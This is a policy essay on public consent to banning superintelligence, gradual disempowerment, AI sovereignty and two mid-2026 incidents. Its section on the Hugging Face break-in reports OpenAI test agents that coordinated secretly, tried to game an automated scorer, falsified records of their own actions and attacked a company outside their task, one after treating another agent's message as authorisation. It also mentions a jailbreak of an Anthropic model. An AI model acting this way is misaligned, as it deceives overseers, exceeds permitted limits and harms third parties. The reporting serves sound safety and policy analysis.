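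"Buy-in" is a looser word, and the Statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is enough, or whether a referendum, a vote in parliament or an opinion poll would settle the matter. This probably helped it attract signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. But a government that wanted to enact the Statement would have to answer all of those questions first.

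Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced later that month. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes him as saying, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

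The bill gives the decision to Congress and the agency. Voters would take part only by electing their representatives, and people in other countries only through agreements negotiated with the U.S. government. The bill is also stricter than the Statement, which describes how the prohibition could end. If the public changed its mind after the bill passed, it would have to persuade a later Congress to repeal the law.

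The two texts also prohibit different things. The Statement's preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems capable of disempowering humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the introduced text goes further, banning any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw products already in use.

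This criticism, from a libertarian magazine, matters for the consent argument because someone who signs a statement against superintelligence has not agreed to ban the coding assistant they use at work. If the sponsors want to claim the public's authority for the bill, they have to ask the public about what the bill prohibits. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might also attract Republicans.

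*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Its chances have improved somewhat since the midterm elections. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. Trump could still veto the bill.

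The closest thing to a conservative version of this argument is a declaration issued in March 2026 by a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations, which Hardin (2026) describes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* states that "Humanity must remain in control" and that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In September, Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist and former Trump adviser, at a "Pro-Human Assembly" where both attacked technology oligarchs.

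The declaration repeats the Statement's prohibition with both of its conditions, so the coalition did not weaken its central demand as unions and conservative broadcasters joined. Keeping that demand intact while gaining supporters is one requirement for a frame that helps AI safety. It is harder to tell whether the appeal to the public brought these groups in. They may have signed because they fear for jobs, children or human life, and would have signed even if the text had never mentioned public buy-in.

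### Companies, governments and machines

People who say "the people should decide" may be objecting to companies, to a government that acts without its people, or to AI systems themselves. The sponsors of the American bill object to both companies and AI systems when they promise to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

The remedy against companies is ordinary law. Legislators can license companies, fine them or forbid what they do, and a company with offices and bank accounts in the country mostly has to comply. If the legislators are freely elected, their vote is a reasonable stand-in for public consent.

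Ordinary law is less help against a government, because governments write and enforce the law. If the US government took over the leading laboratories and had them build superintelligence in a secret military programme, the oligarchs would lose control, but the public would have no more say than before. Citizens would need rules that bind the state, such as a compulsory vote in the legislature, courts that can order disclosure, and protection for officials who refuse to take part. The Sanders and Casar summary bars every "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but a cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, and its head would normally answer to the president.

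No vote can bind an AI system that evades its operators. The remedies are either technical, such as oversight and a working off switch, or a decision not to build the system. Public consent can therefore make a difference only before a system escapes human control. A referendum on whether to keep a superintelligence would be pointless if nobody could carry out a vote to remove it.

A coalition can stay vague about whom it opposes while it is only collecting signatures, but its members' differences matter once it has to choose a policy. For example, public ownership of the AI laboratories would please a socialist who objects to oligarchs and alarm a conservative who fears the federal government. It also would not make the models any easier to control.

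### How citizens could lose their hold on the state

The three opponents become less separate in the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about states with why governments serve their citizens at all. Elections are an obvious reason, but they think states' need for their people may matter more. States need workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the government, soldiers to defend it, and a population that mostly obeys the law without coercion. A state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to staff the police, and police officers can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

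Some states, which political scientists call "rentier states", already depend less on their citizens because they get their income largely from oil or similar sources. Their rulers do not have to tax the population much and can use the oil or similar revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. Citizens who pay little tax also tend to take less part in politics.

AI could put every government in that position. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generate, and a government would lose little by neglecting its people's education or health. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer people whose refusal could stop the government, and would make protests easier to predict and prevent. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to understand without an AI to explain them.

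Nobody has to plan any of this. A ministry automates to save money, and an army automates because rival armies have. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues write that humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty".

The obvious remedies may make things worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid an income to everyone who had lost a job, it would solve the economic problem, but people whose taxes the state used to need would now depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would give the government economic leverage over its citizens.

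So far the argument shows only that citizens could lose power to their rulers, and a small group of humans could still be firmly in control. For it to show a loss of human control, competition must force the rulers to delegate to AI as well. A general who insists on approving every manoeuvre loses to an army that lets its AI systems decide, and a minister who reads every draft law falls behind one who does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to be displaced by those who give in. In the end nobody directs the whole system, even though no machine has rebelled and each one may still be following its instructions.

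People can therefore refuse consent effectively only while governments and companies still need them to work, pay taxes and obey. If they wait until those needs are gone, they may still have the right to vote but little influence through it.

The argument rests on history and reasoning about incentives, and the history has exceptions. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it grew rich on oil, and it remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Both cases suggest that political rights can outlast the state's economic need for the people who hold them, at least where institutions are already strong. But pensioners live among voters who work and expect to retire, and neither case shows what would happen if the state stopped needing nearly everybody.

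*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection. Scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines, but the decline might interrupt the progress. Mass unemployment could destroy the demand that pays for new data centres, or provoke a revolt while governments still rely on human soldiers. Such an interruption could spare humanity the final stage, though with serious harm along the way.

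The process is at most in its early stages. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put labour's share of American national income at about 60% for over a century. They suggest tracking that share, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. The direction they describe seems right, but the historical evidence gives little idea of how fast or how far it would go.

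### When the majority wants to race

Popular sovereignty is a principle about who decides, and the people may decide to race. American voters elected a president who favours acceleration. They might do so again, especially if a candidate told them that China was about to win.

Recent votes suggest a more cautious public. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterms, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message". But a resident can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence. Campaigners' own polling finds 64% support for the Statement, as thezvi noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but a poll taken in calm conditions is a poor guide to how people would vote during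 an arms race.

Supporters of the Statement can reply that it also requires a scientific consensus on safety before the prohibition is lifted. This requirement protects against a reckless majority, but it also means that the people are not fully sovereign, since they can refuse superintelligence but cannot authorise it alone.

A rule that stops voters from choosing to build AI that nobody could control is defensible. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, on the reasoning that one majority should not take away the power of all later ones to decide. A vote to build an uncontrollable system would also take away that power. But this argument applies only to systems that really are uncontrollable, and scientists may disagree about which those are.

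Refusing to advance AI also harms people, and they may not have consented either. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs. Ending a pause would come too late for patients who had died waiting for a cure, but society could still end it, whereas it could not regain control of AI once lost. This favours caution when the risk is serious, but it does not justify an indefinite pause on systems whose dangers people understand and can manage.

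More direct democracy might help less than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI systems increasingly shape. If voters got most of their news and advice from AI products, the makers of those products could produce the "strong public buy-in" that is supposed to restrain them.

### A national vote on a global risk

If superintelligence would change everyone's future, the first premise of the consent argument implies that a vote in Congress is not enough, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the Statement's signatories, argues on grounds of fairness that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the gains. Burnham's appeal for elected governments to shape AI has the same limit, since people in Nigeria do not elect the British or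 American government.

No existing institution could hold a world referendum. The practical substitute is a treaty, and Sanders and Casar would make it official American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But the parties to a treaty are governments, including some that never consult their own people.

A better reply is that a national vote to build superintelligence needs wider consent than a national vote not to build it. A vote to build it exposes people in other countries to a risk they have not accepted, while a vote against building it only deprives them of some possible benefits. Americans can therefore legitimately refuse superintelligence on their own, but cannot legitimately authorise it for everyone else.

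This settles who has the right to refuse, but one country's refusal may not stop superintelligence. Another country might take the lead, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose populations had the least influence. National consent therefore needs international agreement to be effective. The promise of agreement also gives voters a reason to refuse that they would lack if they expected a rival to carry on.

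### Sovereignty claimed against citizens

Governments that speak of AI sovereignty often mean their own authority, and some use that authority against the people in whose name they claim it. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by researchers who worked on Freedom House's annual survey of internet freedom, collects examples. Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and its science agency has released a language model meant to understand Thai culture. A member of Vietnam's Politburo has described AI investment as a way to affirm "historical sovereignty" in the digital realm. Vietnam, like China, requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects.

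Surveillance and isolation are also worries. American officials and members of Congress have scrutinised G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, over its apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms. Russia and Belarus plan to build AI on "fundamental and traditional values", which they also cite to justify blocking foreign websites. Iran has announced a national AI platform that one of its scientists said would work even if the country were cut off from the global internet.

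Much of this evidence concerns what governments could do with the systems, or have done with earlier technology. In the most direct test that Just Security cites, the media research laboratory Gazzetta found that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively. The model was under firm human control when it withheld those answers, but Chinese workers were not the people controlling it.

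A defender of popular sovereignty can reply that these governments are abusing the word "sovereignty". If authority comes from the people, a state that hides information from them violates their sovereignty, which gives the principle's defenders a reason to condemn it. This is correct, but officials can still switch between the people's sovereignty and the state's. A minister can ask for money so that "the nation" controls its AI, and then treat the ministry's control as the nation's.

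The abuse also makes gradual disempowerment more likely. A government that can watch and censor with AI needs fewer willing officials, and citizens find it harder to object when the government presents buying the system as a matter of national independence. Just Security recommends human rights assessments, limits on data collection, and consultation with affected communities. Those safeguards suit democracies such as Brazil, where civil society groups are already pressing for them. Authoritarian governments have little reason to adopt them, so Just Security also asks the technology companies that supply these governments to check how their products will be used. Many of those companies are American or Chinese, so when they refuse a sale, citizens will depend partly for their protection on foreign companies they have no vote over.

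## Two incidents in mid-2026 that separate the two kinds of control

In June 2026, countries that relied on Anthropic's newest AI models lost access to them by order of the American government, although the models were working much as Anthropic intended. In July, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing, although the company and its main victim were both American. The two incidents are good evidence that national control and human control can fail separately. The different demands they prompted bear on whether talk of sovereignty helps AI safety or fuels an AI race.

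### The June export-control directive

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

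The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two grounds for it. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

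Both grounds needed a new reading of the law. Until then the department had claimed control over a model's weights or source code at most, and three times between 2009 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement that applies to every foreigner in every country, whatever they want the product for. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

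The reported reason was cyber-security. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

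The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations. The department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nineteen days. Its new filter blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

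Nobody reported that either model had escaped anyone's control. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic withdrew a product that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This is strong evidence that people can still switch off a leading AI model. The jailbreak complicates this a little, because a jailbroken model does something its maker tried to prevent, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. But a jailbroken model is obeying its user, so the danger was misuse.

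National control failed in the countries that depend on American models. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting Fable and British companies had been testing it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but that gave British users no claim to keep the model.

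### Calls for rival models

European politicians responded within a day. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected their statements. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, who leads France's far-right National Rally, wanted faster support for Mistral, the French company that is Europe's most credible developer of advanced models. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, asked for his Fable back and also called for Dutch models. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed high energy costs and an "emphasis on safety not opportunity" for leaving Britain behind.

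Washington had restricted the models in the name of security, and these politicians concluded that more countries should build similar ones. If those countries succeeded, more companies would have systems with the hacking abilities that worried the Commerce Department, and the department would have no say over the new systems. Tugendhat's complaint is the most troubling of these for AI safety, because he counts safety work among the reasons for Britain's loss of sovereignty. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also drew a military lesson, saying that the central question for national security is now "a question of our AI capability" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

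This reaction has a precedent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by two University of Surrey researchers, compares the directive to American control of GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while China built another and Russia revived a third. The comparison explains why reassurance between allies may not be enough. But a spare frontier AI laboratory might endanger people, unlike a spare navigation system.

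Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could build a frontier model. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they treat as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. For countries starting with little, they recommend domestically controlled computers that can run open-weight or licensed models, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend having people who can test models independently, for tens of millions of dollars a year. These measures would make the next cut-off less disruptive without adding a competitor at the frontier.

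By their argument, access to frontier models is still a matter of national defence. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a country that loses access to the best closed models may have to defend itself against capable attacks with weaker tools. A British and American government test in July supports part of this. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated intrusion into a company network once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The directive therefore withheld something valuable from hostile users, but it also withheld it from allied defenders, and hostile users could still turn to open-weight models.

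Other reactions to the shutdown were less likely to speed up a race. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron explored access through "trusted partners" with other leaders and AI company heads at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, one of several ideas for building frontier AI among allies. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, accepted that the Americans were right to take the security risk seriously, but in Techstrong IT's *Sovereignty Backlash Follows US Calls to Block Mythos Access in Europe* she objected to building on access that a foreign government can remove overnight. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told Nolan that the story of a race "plays into the hands" of the companies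 developing the technology. She preferred smaller models and alliances.

The European Commission took up the demands for both frontier models and access in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026. It warns that Europe will remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off" unless it has its own computing power, models and data. The Commission calls for sovereign frontier AI, which it expects to require hundreds of billions of euros in investment. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* describes this as a reversal of the Commission's old preference for regulating while others build. But the plan also promises that the EU will be able to evaluate advanced models by 2027.

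### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into target software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards to learn what they could do, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

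The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work and looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them on tasks they could not do. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, which did not make the check they were trying to defeat, and the attack gained them nothing.

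People were slow to notice what the agents were doing. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant that activity was. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

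METR's investigation has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable and whose work people could only partly check.

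The United States clearly had national control, since its government had just shown how quickly it could act against an AI company. But the June directive governed which foreigners could use a model, while the break-in came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The two episodes overlapped. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos, agents in OpenAI's training runs gained administrator rights over one of the company's internal systems, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing.

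### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Many news reports said the model "went rogue", including Fatimah's (2026) report for Deutsche Welle, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the phrase hides ordinary human failures. People at OpenAI chose to run the models with reduced safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. The models had instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and they found some because nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries. On this account, the incident was a failure of containment, and talk of a machine's intentions shifts blame away from the people responsible.

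OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company had tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using them on these tests. It estimates they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product. These precautions already existed. Woodward and Rogoyski are also right that rules on public model releases would not have covered an internal test, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers without owning a frontier model.

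The claim that the models did as instructed is less well supported. Woodward and Rogoyski base it on OpenAI's first disclosure and press reports from July. The fuller accounts came out on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice software, and some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside that task. One held back for this reason, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Other agents read the same message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but the instructions alone cannot explain why some agents took part and others refused.

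Nobody can reliably direct an agent that stays within its task only when its containment is perfect. The agents therefore cannot be said to have been under control just because better containment might well have prevented the break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski come close to saying this when they write that a system with no grasp of its operator's intent will take whatever route reaches its objective, including routes the operator would have forbidden. AI safety researchers have long worried about this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. This is her personal view, and it does not depend on the agents having anything like malice.

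"Rogue" is therefore a poor word for the incident, but the UN panel's broad sense of "loss of control" still applies. OpenAI needs to fix both its test environment and its models.

### What each incident led people to demand

After OpenAI's disclosure, the main demands were for shared or independent scrutiny. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes his call for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. This position also served Hugging Face's interests, since its business is sharing open models. METR asked for independent investigators who could run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause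 investigations*. The UN's scientific panel and British parliamentarians later used the incident to argue for stronger oversight.

Few people treated the break-in as a reason to build a national model. Some did draw a sovereignty lesson from the same concerns, including the head of the cloud company Civo in Britain's kill-switch debate. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports of AI systems attacking other companies, from OpenAI and from Meta, among the fears that make sovereign capability look more urgent.

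Some apparent responses to the break-in had other causes. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and Hugging Face said that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski trace that statement to reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The European Commission's plan for an evaluation capacity cannot have been a response either, because the Commission published it two weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were involved.

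The June shutdown led to some safety work. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic also promised the American government early access to models and their safeguards, joint research and faster warnings about misuse. National control helped the government obtain that oversight. Other governments had no comparable leverage, which may be why many of their politicians talked about building models instead.

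The reactions probably differed because the June shutdown took away a product people abroad were using, and a politician could promise them a replacement. The July break-in took away nothing they could see, and a French or Dutch model would not have protected Hugging Face. Some of the contrast may also reflect what different groups usually ask for, since most of the quoted reactions to the shutdown came from politicians, while researchers and technology companies dominated the early response to the break-in.

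### How much two cases can prove

The two incidents show that either kind of control can fail while the other holds, but they don't show how often this happens or whether sovereignty language changed what governments did.

Several governments already had plans when the shutdown came. The Commission had published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the directive. The package includes a proposed law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and targets about €422 billion of investment across several technologies over a decade. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* dates the pressure for the July plan to April, when Anthropic first launched Mythos, and says the export controls added urgency. *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call*, from the European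 AI Forum, an industry body that had warned of such a cut-off for years, uses the shutdown to demand a summit on AI sovereignty.

Europeans also had other reasons to distrust dependence on America. Nolan mentions President Trump's tariffs and his demand that Denmark give up Greenland. Europeans also worried about American access to their data. Lawfare distinguishes Washington's "kill switch", which cuts off a service, from its "long arm", which can force an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, had singled out a "long arm" law when explaining why American providers would struggle to meet Europe's strictest new requirements. Spending on European cloud services might therefore have risen even if Fable had stayed online.

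The most likely direct effect of the shutdown is modest. The July plan promises emergency measures for when a provider or a foreign authority withdraws a model with advanced cyber capabilities. These measures prepare for losing access and do not add a competitor to the AI race. The calls for European frontier models are harder to attribute to the shutdown, since a politician's post the morning after commits no money. The procurement rules in the June package are a better test. As proposed before the shutdown, they would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts. If the final law raises that share, there will be stronger evidence that the directive changed policy.

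## How official texts combine sovereignty and human control

The procurement rules in that package belong to a large group of official texts written since 2023 that promise somebody control over AI. The promises differ in who is to have control, over what, and against what threat. When governments write about sovereignty, they usually mean a state's control over the technology it depends on, and the threat is a foreign company or power. When they write about human control, they mean people's control over an AI system, and the threat is the behaviour of the system itself.

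### Europe's separate texts on dependence and loss of control

In November 2025, EU governments issued a non-binding Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty at a summit in Berlin. They described digital sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own technology, while still working with partners abroad. They want the EU and its member states to control infrastructure, data and key technologies, and they see dependence on suppliers outside the EU as the threat.

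The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would put part of this ambition into law. The Commission wants to sort cloud services into sovereignty tiers and reserve the strictest standard for a small share of public contracts. A ministry could learn from a service's tier how exposed its provider is to foreign control, but not whether an AI agent running on that provider's machines will follow instructions.

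Europe's rules on loss of control are in a different document, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it mentions include deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and models that improve AI on their own.

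Companies that sign the code promise to test for these risks and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the first report is due within five days. The commitments depend on how capable the model is and whether the company offers it in Europe, so they are the same for French, American and Chinese developers.

Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer or require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Here national control (in this case, control by a union of states) serves human control, and Europe does not need to own any models for this to work. However, the Commission's power is limited to the European market, so it can keep a dangerous model away from European customers but cannot switch it off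 in California. It would also have had little power over the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Dublin meeting

EU leaders took up both subjects at one meeting a year after the Berlin declaration. António Costa, president of the European Council, where the heads of the member states meet, invited them to Dublin to discuss AI in a letter of 3 November 2026, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (Costa, 2026). He explained that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed", as quoted in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Costa announced the plan in a post that put both ideas in a single sentence. The leaders would discuss how the EU could strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty, and how it could contribute to international cooperation on AI governance, according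 to *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The Dublin summit agenda again separated sovereignty from AI's risks. According to *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026), the leaders would first discuss competitiveness and sovereignty, specifically how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in the AI value chain. They would then discuss AI's risks, safety and security, and how Europe could help govern advanced AI internationally.

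The choice of speakers followed the same division. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, the company with perhaps the most to gain from European spending on sovereignty. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. While the leaders debated, Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*).

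A steering note for the leaders set out the case for sovereignty. According to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026), it listed computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software as inputs that Europe gets from outside. It added that European investors had not matched some of the large, risky investments that foreign investors make. The leaders also had a recent example of dependence in Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had throttled Ukraine's drones the month before. Carolan expected the subject to come up at a wider European security summit in Dublin the day before the AI meeting. Europe's planned alternative to SpaceX's Starlink satellites is not due until 2029.

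The discussion of risk covered far more than human control. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) lists fundamental rights, children's rights, democratic processes, jobs, market concentration, cybersecurity, and AI's wider implications for safety and security. A system that escapes its operators' control would fall under wider safety and security. Market concentration could fit equally well under sovereignty, since most of the dominant companies are foreign.

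Informal meetings of EU leaders do not adopt formal conclusions, so the outcome has to be pieced together from participants' announcements. Their statements on sovereignty were about funding and dates. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Costa expected the EU's next long-term budget, particularly a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, to play a decisive role. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, estimated that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. President Macron announced a gathering of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. On risk, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, and its effects on society will be a central theme of a Social Summit the same year.

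The meeting in late 2026 was always likely to produce more news about money than about safety, because the EU already had a law on the risks of advanced models but had not settled how to pay for its own AI industry. So although Stanciuc describes the agenda as "competitiveness first", that emphasis does not show that Europe's leaders only pay lip service to safety. Funding was also uncertain, because the plan for seven "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, had stalled in a dispute between member states over the budget, and the leaders did not specify how governments and private investors would share the cost.

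The leaders seem to have missed the obvious connection between the two discussions. If Europe spends public money on advanced models, it can set conditions for the recipients, such as letting outside testers examine a model before its release or stopping a training run when tests go badly. Neither Xinhua nor EconoTimes reports a decision to attach any such condition.

Costa made a looser connection after the meeting, saying, "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed." The argument is that businesses and public offices will not adopt European AI unless people trust it, so an industrial strategy needs safety. This argument gives a finance minister a reason to care about safety, and it may well be true of ordinary products. But it is a weak basis for preventing loss of control, because the public may trust an unsafe system if nobody has found its faults, and a laboratory can lose control of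 a model that no customer has ever used.

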